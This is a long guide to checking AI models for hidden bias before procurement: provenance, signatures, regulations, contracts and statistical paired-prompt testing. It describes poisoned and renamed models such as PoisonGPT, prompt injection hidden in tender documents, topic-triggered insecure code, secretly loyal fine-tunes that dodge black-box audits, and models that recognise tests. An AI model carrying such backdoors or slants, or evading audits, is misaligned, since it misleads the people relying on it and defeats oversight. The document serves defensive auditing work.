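An office needs more than a familiar name to trust a model, because anyone can imitate a name. Before running any tests, it can identify the exact model and the earlier models it was built from, read what independent evaluators have found, verify the files, and write what it learns into the contract. These checks reduce the number of unknown people who could have biased the model and establish who is responsible if something is wrong with it, but they can't prove that it is unbiased.

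### Identifying the model and its ancestors

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the French company Mithril Security, showed in *PoisonGPT* how an organisation could download a tampered model by mistake. They edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The altered model answered most other questions as the original did.

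The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on the ToxiGen benchmark, but ToxiGen is about hateful language, so it was unlikely to reveal a falsehood about the moon.

The demonstration did little harm. The fake page carried a notice that it wasn't the real EleutherAI, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, and Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced that the model was malicious. But whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI release in 2026 used a similar trick to spread malware.

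An organisation can avoid imitations fairly easily if it is careful. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the EleutherAI name, for example, so following the link from the maker's website is safer than searching Hugging Face.

The buyer also needs to know the exact version, because one name can cover several models. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike distinguishes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, from smaller models that people also call R1. These are distilled models, which started from other base models and learned from R1's answers. One of them started from Meta's Llama, so it is both a Meta model and a DeepSeek model.

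Companies may not volunteer this history. In a joint November report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees' examples included Cursor's Composer 2 and Airbnb, which uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

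The committees relied on company documents, briefings and outside research, so their findings are better evidence of how widely companies use these models than of how the models affect a summary. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the committees' estimate that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading hub.

The committees' chairmen want suppliers to provide an *AI bill of materials*, which is a list of what went into a model. A useful one names the base model, the datasets, and everyone who trained, merged or compressed the model afterwards. It should also name any model that generated training examples, because comparing weights won't reveal distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The list is only the supplier's own account, and a supplier may not know what its own suppliers did. It is still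 useful because the customer can make a specific complaint about a false entry and can investigate any entry marked "unknown".

### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

Once an office knows which model it has, it can look for published tests of it. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

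That announcement gives the ratio but not the rates. DeepSeek's models could have repeated 4% of the narratives to the American models' 1%, which an office might accept, or 60% to their 15%, which it probably wouldn't. Either way, the American models repeated some of them, which is unsurprising given how much state media text is on the web.

Another CAISI result may matter more to an office whose model reads documents from outside. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. A bidder could, for example, hide an instruction in a tender document telling the model to praise the bid. The bias would then come from the bidder, who would be exploiting a weakness the maker had left in the model.

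CAISI is a capable evaluator, but it works for a government that promotes American AI. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", and its instructions are to study models from China. A buyer can take the measurements seriously and ignore the promotion. The tested models are also more than a year old, and a result for DeepSeek V3.1 is only weak evidence about later versions.

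CrowdStrike's researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 ordinary purposes unrelated to politics, and varied a few words about who the code was for. Without those words, 19% of the answers contained serious security flaws. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. The researchers sent each task five times, so the Tibet figure rests on 250 answers, of which 68 had serious flaws, about 20 more than the baseline would predict. They also tried 121 combinations of words, and one of those could easily have reached 25% by chance, so a single high figure is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that several politically sensitive terms, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China),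 led to significantly less secure code.

Another AI model judged whether the code was secure. CrowdStrike checked this judge against a person's ratings of 85 answers and found it 91% accurate. Its errors could explain the result only if they fell mostly on the answers that mentioned sensitive subjects.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer, but its reply was only a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its own app, so the refusals must come from the weights. The smaller Llama model distilled from R1 often showed stronger biases than R1.

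CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for critics of the Chinese government. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then affect its work on anything that mentions them. If so, this is an unintended side effect that resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic. CrowdStrike didn't test summaries, so we don't know whether the model would also do worse at summarising a report about a Tibetan supplier, but the study gives an office good reason to check.

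European agencies have examined newer models and derived ones. *Your AI Tool Might Have a Political Agenda*, a blog post that relays their findings, says Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency counted about 2,800 models derived from Qwen, whose censorship varies by topic. The agency tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and concluded that none was "completely free of Chinese information guidance". That is a very demanding standard, and CAISI's American models might fail it too. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model with a local brand name has lost what its base model learned.

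According to the same post, Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, stopped working when researchers asked about the trial of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, which looked like a technical fault. Someone preparing a briefing would probably try a different question, and the trial might never appear in it.

Much official attention has since moved to hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cites NIST's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. This finding matters for national security, but an office can't use it to predict how the model would summarise a file.

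### The same questions for American suppliers

As instructed, CAISI looks for bias in Chinese models, and it uses American models as the yardstick, so an American model can have a clean record because no official body has examined it. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the CrowdStrike findings alongside the behaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot.

The instructions given to this chatbot, Grok, caused problems at least three times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's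 prompts. In July, after new instructions encouraged it to make politically incorrect claims, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the instructions it believed had caused the posts.

All three changes were to the system prompt of xAI's public chatbot, so a business that supplied its own system prompt might not have noticed any difference. Users discovered the problems because the answers were bizarre or because they got Grok to reveal its instructions. A subtler instruction, such as one to speak slightly more favourably of the owner's other companies, might have lasted much longer.

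Publishing the prompts is an improvement, but customers still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. An office choosing any hosted service, American or not, should ask who can change the prompt, whether a second person must approve a change, and whether customers hear about it beforehand. Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions is a separate issue, and xAI attributed it to the model itself.

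### What hashes and signatures prove

An evaluation applies to one version of a model, so the office has to confirm that its files are that version. It can do this by comparing the *hash* (a type of checksum) of each file with that of the evaluated file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The office has to get the correct hash from a trustworthy source. Someone who downloaded the model from "EleuterAI" and compared it with a hash on the same page would have found a match, because the file was the one the impostors had uploaded. Comparing it with a hash from the maker's own website would have revealed the substitution.

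A publisher can add a *digital signature* by signing the hash with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool that does this for AI models. It hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Covering every file matters because an attacker could alter only the chat template and leave the weights alone. Publishers can also record their signatures in a public log, where they may notice any that they didn't make.

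A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key released these files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show whether the model is biased, because a maker can sign a model that it slanted itself or one whose training data somebody else polluted. The impostors behind "EleuterAI" could also have signed their files, so the office has to check whose signature it is as well as whether it is valid.

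The maker's signature also doesn't cover the files that many offices want to run. A large model often has to be compressed to fit on an office's computers, and strangers upload ready-made compressed copies. Compression changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the signature no longer applies. An office can avoid relying on a stranger's copy by getting a compressed one from the maker or by compressing the signed original itself.

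Mithril proposed going further, with secure hardware that would certify which data and code had produced a model. Huynh and Hardouin were advertising their company's own product, but the idea would fill a real gap, because a signature alone doesn't show how a model was trained. An office would still have to judge whether the data was slanted, and with billions of pages, it could read only a sample.

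File checks also protect against ordinary malware. Files in some older model formats can run hidden code when loaded. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers, but a model saved in it can still be biased.

### What the rules require

American restrictions mostly depend on where a model comes from. The main one in force is section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, whose text appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills that would go further. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers the recommendations of the two House chairmen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a milder idea.

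| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | In force | Bars AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, from Pentagon systems and contract work |
| Senate's defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Proposal in October 2026 | Would add Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and others, and models derived from theirs |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill introduced in October 2026 | Would bar federal agencies from models by "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them |
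| House chairmen's report | Recommendations, November 2026 | Would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure |
| Disclosure plan | Under discussion in November 2026 | Would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models |

Section 1532 bans AI only from DeepSeek and High Flyer, although WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. For other companies in those countries, the statute requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance, which would then bind contractors. A contractor who uses Qwen should therefore read the statute rather than rely on a summary, and find out whether the Secretary has issued any guidance.

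The Senate's proposal to cover derived models makes sense, since renaming a model or training it a little more doesn't remove what it learned. It would also be difficult to enforce, because it includes distilled models and a contractor may have no way of knowing which model wrote the examples its supplier used.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. High-risk systems include those used to choose job applicants or decide who receives public benefits, but a tool that summarises the news for a ministry would usually fall outside the category. Article 15 is also mainly about attacks by outsiders. Article 10 is more relevant to a maker that slants its own model. It requires providers to examine their data for biases, but only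 those likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, which would hardly include a preference for one shipbuilder.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so buyers should check when they take effect.

A model can satisfy all of these rules and still be biased. The American bans may keep out some biased models, but they would allow a poisoned fine-tune of an American model.

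### Writing it into the contract

The best template for a contract is the new AI clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it lets the government test a language model for bias and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.

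A contractor also has seven days to report any "material change that materially increases" bias in the model's output. That wording gives the contractor a lot of discretion over what to report, and a contractor that doesn't measure bias won't find any increase. A private buyer could set more specific terms by agreeing on test questions with the supplier, having the supplier rerun them before every update, and keeping the right to refuse the update.

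Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued during the consultation that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle is reasonable for privacy, because a model running on the buyer's own computers needn't send anything to its maker. It works less well for bias, which the maker can build into the weights before the model processes any of the buyer's data.

GSA partly recognised the difference. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause defines a fully open model as one whose weights, training data and code are all public. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's requirements on foreign control down the supply chain for these models. Wiley notes that this exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. The distinction is sensible, since outsiders can search a model's training data for planted text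 only if they have access to it.

An office's contract with its supplier should name the model's exact version and hash, include the bill of materials, and require notice before anyone changes the model or its system prompt. It should also let the office return to the previous version. These terms do not prevent bias, but they mean the supplier has to explain it.

Someone who downloads a free model usually has nobody to make such a contract with. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Their own engineers therefore have to do the work that a contract would require of a supplier.

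### The case for open weights

There are good reasons to accept that burden. Open-weight models are cheap, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Bot Mutiny reports that the top American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. An office that refuses all Chinese models may therefore have to pay more or accept worse summaries, whose ordinary mistakes can also do harm.

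Running a model on one's own computers also gives more control. According to IANS, the House committees accepted that a Chinese model on American servers is much less likely to pass customers' data directly to China. A downloaded model stays usable even if its maker changes the terms for later versions, and an employee of the maker cannot rewrite its instructions overnight, as one did with Grok's.

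Open weights also let outsiders investigate a model. CrowdStrike could attribute DeepSeek's refusals to the model's weights because it had access to them. With a hosted service, a tester sees only the answers and can't tell whether the weights, a system prompt or a filter caused a refusal. Chinese models have a long record of known faults, perhaps partly because researchers can inspect their weights. A shorter record doesn't show that a model has fewer faults.

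But being able to inspect a model helps only if someone does. A small office without technical staff gains little from having the weights unless it can rely on other people's work, and most of that work is on famous models. An obscure derived model may never have been independently tested, even though it is just as open.

### Choosing between three offers

Suppose a city's purchasing department wants a model to summarise bids, many of them confidential. It can download a well-known open-weight model from its maker, download a fine-tuned copy from an anonymous uploader who says it summarises bids better, or subscribe to a vendor's hosted service.

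| | Original release | Anonymous fine-tune | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have biased it | The maker, or polluters of its data | The same people, and the uploader | The maker, the vendor, or polluters of either's data |
| Published evaluations | Probably several | Only of its parent | Perhaps of an earlier version |
| What file checks can prove | That the files are the maker's | That the files are the uploader's | Nothing, as the city has no files |
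| Changes without the city's consent | No | No | Yes, unless the contract forbids them |
| Who answers for it | Usually nobody | Nobody | The vendor |

The city should reject the anonymous fine-tune first. Nobody can check the motives of whoever made it, and evaluations of the original model don't cover the changes they made. If the fine-tune really does summarise tenders better, the city could fine-tune the original model itself on its own past summaries. AISLE's demonstration suggests that the computing would cost little. Collecting good examples is harder, and the city would have to make sure that the past summaries hadn't favoured anyone.

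The choice between the other two depends mainly on the city's staff. If the city has people who can run and test a model, the original release is better for confidential bids, because the files stay in the building and a test done in January still applies in June. Without such people, a hosted service under a strong contract is probably safer than a downloaded model that nobody maintains. The contract would have to fix the version, and the city would have to find out which base model the vendor uses.

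If a Chinese state-owned company is bidding for the contract and the model was originally released by a Chinese maker, the city has a specific reason to doubt the model's output on that tender, even if its signature is valid. The city could use a model from another country for that tender, or have two models from different makers summarise every bid and a person review any disagreements. The same caution would apply to an American model if its maker's owner also owned one of the bidders.

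## Testing the model's answers for a hidden slant

An office can test a model for slant without seeing its weights or training data. It gives the model two versions of a task that differ in one detail, such as the name of a supplier, and compares the answers. Testers call the two versions *paired prompts*. A single pair proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Most of the effort therefore goes into writing enough pairs, scoring the answers fairly and working out whether a difference could be due to chance.

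### Writing the pairs

The city that wants a model to summarise bids could start with bids it has already dealt with. For each one, a member of staff makes two copies of the file, one naming Supplier A and the other Supplier B. They change anything else that identifies the bidder, such as its address, products or director, and keep the rest identical. They then instruct the model to summarise each copy using only what is in the file. The model may contain other information about either company, some of it true, but that information doesn't belong in the summary.

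Real files also make the test harder to recognise. Some models can detect when they are being tested. Kaplan (2026) warns in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a model can defeat any test of its answers if it behaves differently on test-like questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also favours realistic, open-ended requests, but its test leaves out web search. An office whose product searches the web should test it with search on as well.

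*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses paired prompts to test whether models favour some countries over others. Each of its 61 scenarios describes one country violating international law at another's expense, and is run again with the two countries' roles reversed. The scenarios use invented place names such as "Eastville" and are set in the future so that none matches a real event. Seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor and defend the target.

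Another model compared the two answers in each pair. It gave up to three points for each of five kinds of difference: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards applied and who got the blame. A pair could score from 0 (even treatment) to 15.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers included control pairs of invented countries and of real countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. For six of them, unevenness increased most in loaded wording. The depth of the arguments varied a lot even between invented countries, so a test of depth alone would mostly have measured inconsistency.

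Testing models of different origins helped to locate the problem. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than on the other pairs in conflict or tension. No other model scored more than 0.55 points higher. An office that tested only Qwen couldn't have known whether all models showed the same increase. MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese, didn't show it, so knowing which country a model comes from doesn't replace testing it.

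Refusals need to be counted separately. In 22.3% of these pairs, one Qwen model rejected the premise of the scenario for only one of the two countries, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. When Abboud and colleagues left out all pairs with refusals or rejected premises, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Staff would notice a refusal but might miss a change in wording. GPT-OSS-120B had the most even score, partly because it often refused both versions.

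Small choices in the prompts can change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two studies that show this. In the first, by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same social group produced biases of different sizes and even opposite directions. In the second, Vohra and Ravikiran tested applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. They found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons, and whether the model had to rate or rank the applicants mattered about as much as the names did. The city should therefore use several company names from each country it is concerned about, and test rankings if it wants the model to rank bids.

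In many languages, a tester who wants to change a person's gender has to change more than the pronoun. A Spanish engineer is an *ingeniero* or an *ingeniera*, so changing only the pronoun creates a grammatical error, and the model may react to that. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) handles this by swapping the pronoun and the occupation together. It also varies the order of the options, because a model may prefer whichever comes first.

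Another kind of paired prompt keeps the topic and reverses the viewpoint. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 mostly American political topics, for example asking for arguments in favour of each party's health policy. It scored six models on whether they helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for Anthropic's own two models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

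A model can score well on average and still be biased on a particular subject. Four months before this test, users had found Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions. xAI may have corrected that by the time of the test, but a model could favour its owner on two topics out of 150 and still score 96%. The city would learn more from testing 200 pairs about its own suppliers than from a published score for American politics.

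### Is it the name, or any change at all?

When a tester swaps a name in a question and the model's answer changes, the model may be reacting to the change in wording rather than to the name. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference between the two figures could easily be chance, so the 14.9% alone does not show gender bias.

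They then repeated an earlier study, which had reported that models' medical advice depended on patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 statistical tests that used a harmless rewording as the baseline, only five found an effect, all from more colourful language and none from gender.

The city should therefore make a third version of each file, with the original name and one sentence reworded. The rewording should change about as much text as the name swap does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the text, one model changed 6% of its answers to one of the questions, and when they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. Running the same prompt several times isn't enough of a comparison. In 14 of 24 cases, the changes the researchers were testing had more effect than the model's own randomness, but in 12 of those 14 they had no clear effect beyond that of a rewording.

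This is a strict standard. A rewording can accidentally change the meaning, which makes a real bias harder to detect, and the repeated study used only 100 patient descriptions. A result no larger than the effect of rewording therefore does not prove that the model is fair.

The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. A slanted model favours the same supplier in pair after pair, rather than favouring each about equally often as an unstable model does. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had a Qwen model read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female reduced the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%. But this changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did, because the model was usually almost certain of the profession.

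The researchers could see this shift because they had the probabilities behind each answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can get these probabilities, but some hosted services don't provide them. The probabilities are also of little use for judging a whole report, so the city could end each prompt with a short question, such as whether to shortlist the bidder, and record the probability of a yes.

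### How many answers it takes

Suppose the city counts how often a summary is unfavourable to the bidder, and wants to be able to tell a rate of 10% for one supplier from 20% for another. There is a standard formula for the number of answers, *n*, that it needs for each supplier:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, so if there is no real difference, the test will wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, so if the rates really are 10% and 20%, the test will detect a difference 80% of the time. Medical researchers use the same formula to plan trials, and *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* works through an example with rates of 5% and 10%.

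| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed for each supplier |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 32 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 433 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,840 |

A small test is enough to find a strong slant. The summariser that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered wrote positive summaries of 65% of the articles containing its trigger, compared with 41% for the original model. By the same formula, fewer than 70 summaries from each model would probably have revealed the difference. Most offices could not run a test large enough to detect a slant of two percentage points, but a slant that small would change few decisions.

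Comparing summaries in pairs, one naming Supplier A and the other Supplier B, can further reduce the number needed. Suppose the city runs 200 pairs. Both summaries are unfavourable in 10 pairs and neither is in 150. Only the summary naming Supplier A is unfavourable in 30 pairs, and only the one naming Supplier B in 10, so the unfavourable rates are 20% for A and 10% for B. *McNemar's test* ignores the 160 pairs in which both summaries have the same result. If the name made no difference, the other 40 should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur fewer than three times in 1,000. With this pattern of disagreement, about 155 pairs would be enough for 80% power. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, includes McNemar's test in a free software package for comparing models.

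The 200 pairs have to come from 200 different files. If the city has only 20 files and runs each ten times, it gets 200 pairs of answers but much less information, because answers about the same file resemble one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that treating related questions as independent can make a result look three times as precise as it is. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but counted it only once when calculating his margins of error.

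Repeated answers still help. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Miller advises against turning down the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the results less precise. The city should test the model at the temperature its staff will use.

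### Rare behaviour and false alarms

A backdoor may affect very few answers. If it affects one answer in 1,000, the chance of missing it in *n* answers is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995, so the city needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The person or program scoring the answers may miss the behaviour when it appears. If the scorer detects it only half the time, the city needs about 6,000 prompts. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of normal answers, 3,000 prompts will produce about 60 false alarms and three real cases.

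The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that set off the behaviour. If the trigger is a password that never appears in the city's files, the city won't find it by testing 3,000 summaries of those files, though the result does suggest that the city is unlikely to set it off by accident. The city can find a trigger such as a company that appears in one file in 1,000 with far fewer prompts by testing that company directly.

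To do that, the city has to think of the company. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits of models trained to favour one politician uncovered almost nothing unless the auditor knew whom to ask about. The city should therefore list everyone who might gain from a slanted report, including bidders, their owners, their governments, and the model's maker and vendor.

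A long list of subjects produces false alarms. If the city tests 100 subjects on which the model is fair, each at the 5% significance level, it can expect about five false alarms and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. By the same arithmetic, about six of the 121 word combinations in CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 would have appeared significant even if none had any effect.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 subjects, the city would accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 2,000 tests. It would then need about 475 answers per supplier instead of 199 to tell 10% from 20%. Chandrahas's package offers two less demanding methods. Holm's procedure applies the strictest threshold only to the most striking result and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some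 false alarms but limits their expected share of all flagged subjects, which suits an office that will investigate every flag anyway.

A simpler approach is to retest every flagged subject with new files. Each false alarm has a one in 20 chance of recurring, so an audit that starts with five has about a one in five chance of ending with any. But a real slant also has to be detected twice. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will do so only 64% of the time.

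Small gaps between models' scores can also be due to chance. Chandrahas checked whether each of nine models in a published ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was reliably better than the next. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps could have been due to chance, even though the test has 14,042 questions. A two-point gap on an office's 200-question test is therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another.

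### Who scores the answers

With 200 files in three versions each, the city has 600 summaries to score for each model it tests. At five minutes per summary, that would take a person 50 hours. Most testers therefore use another model to do the scoring and have people check a sample.

The scorer's instructions matter as much as the choice of scorer. A scorer asked "Is this summary favourable?" can only give an opinion. It is safer to list the main facts in the file beforehand and have the scorer record which ones the summary includes, which comes first and whether the summary recommends the bidder. The list also reveals omissions, which a scorer who sees only the summary would miss. The scorer shouldn't know which model wrote the summary, and should see "the bidder" instead of the company's name.

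Hiding the name matters because a model used as a judge can be biased too. Scoring every answer too low largely cancels out when the city compares two suppliers, but if the judge marks down only Supplier A, the city will wrongly attribute that bias to the model it is testing. Abboud and colleagues had their judge score the answers again with the countries' names hidden. The scores hardly changed, so the judge's bias probably didn't cause the main result, though a different judge might have been more biased.

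*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists other known faults. Judges tend to prefer an answer because of its position, length or sentiment, and they prefer answers they wrote themselves. Abboud and colleagues dealt with position bias by judging every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. They dealt with self-preference by using a judge from Anthropic, none of whose models they were testing. A judge derived or distilled from the tested model would be an especially poor choice, because it might have inherited the same slant and so fail to flag it.

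A second judge, from a different developer, also scored every pair. It scored the models 1.52 to 2.17 points higher for uneven treatment but ranked them in nearly the same order. An office can therefore trust the ranking of models more than any single score.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) shows why a score of zero may not mean that an answer is neutral. Three judges with different political leanings scored an openly left-wing answer, an openly right-wing one and a balanced one, on a scale where positive scores meant left-wing and negative scores meant right-wing. Their average scores were 50.1 for the left-wing answer, −62.3 for the right-wing one and 15.5 for the balanced one. The judges agreed closely, so averaging their scores didn't remove the error. Having a judge score a few answers whose slant is already known, as in this experiment, reveals its neutral point.

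Model judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In Anthropic's test, pairs of model judges agreed on even-handedness 92% to 94% of the time, while people in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models were more accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

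For this reason, people should score some of the answers as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate two figures: the share of truly unfavourable answers that the judge flags, and the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The city can then correct the judge's overall figure:

true rate = (flagged rate − wrongly flagged share) ÷ (correctly flagged share − wrongly flagged share)

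Suppose the judge flags 70% of unfavourable summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 22% of the summaries about Supplier A, the true rate is (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. If it flags 16% of those about Supplier B, the true rate is 10%. The judge's errors reduce the measured gap from ten points to six, so the city needs about 670 answers per supplier to detect it, instead of 199.

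According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when people have scored only a small sample, and a judge's error rates may differ from one tested model to another. The people scoring the sample also make mistakes, so the correction may only make the judge's scores match their errors, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). Two people should score the sample independently, and the city should check how often they disagree before relying on either person's scores.

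Once a judge is good enough, improving it further helps little. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the random variation in his results. Most of the rest came from the tested models. Asking more questions would therefore have improved his results more than using a better judge.

### Settings, updates and "no difference found"

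Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often turn this off to save time or money. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. It had also become 30 percentage points less likely to turn down resources or powers it didn't need, but this change was detectable only with reasoning off.

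Kaplan measured harmful advice and self-interest, so it is uncertain whether reasoning would also hide a preference for a supplier. Anthropic found that reasoning made no significant difference to its own models' political even-handedness. Still, testing with reasoning both on and off only doubles the cost, and an office that tests only with reasoning on, then turns it off to save money, is using an untested configuration.

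Kaplan also recommends comparing the model with itself. The tester runs the whole test twice on the same model and scores the two sets of answers as though they came from different models. Any difference between the two scores is noise. If that difference is as large as the slant the tester measured, the tester has no slant to report.

When a test finds no slant, the tester should state how large a slant it could have missed. Suppose the city collects 200 answers for each supplier, and 10% are unfavourable for both. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points in either direction, so the true rates could still differ by that much. The tester can report that "we found no difference, and a difference of more than six points is unlikely", but the test doesn't support the claim that "the model is unbiased".

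The city should keep its prompts and rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Comparing a model with its earlier version is easier than judging whether it is neutral, because most of the judge's own biases cancel out. But the comparison won't reveal a slant that both versions share.

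### Letting the base model show where to look

Paired prompts work only if the tester picks the right subject. If the model is derived from another, the tester can instead compare the two and use the differences to decide where to look. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a method of this kind for models whose slant is triggered by a single task, like those Chaudhari and colleagues trained to advertise Gibble only in product summaries.

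The method starts with a list of possible tasks (the researchers used 141), each with up to 30 sample prompts. For each prompt, the base model writes a short continuation. The method then runs both the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and records the probability each gives to every possible next token at each position. Because the text is identical, any difference in the probabilities comes from the fine-tuning.

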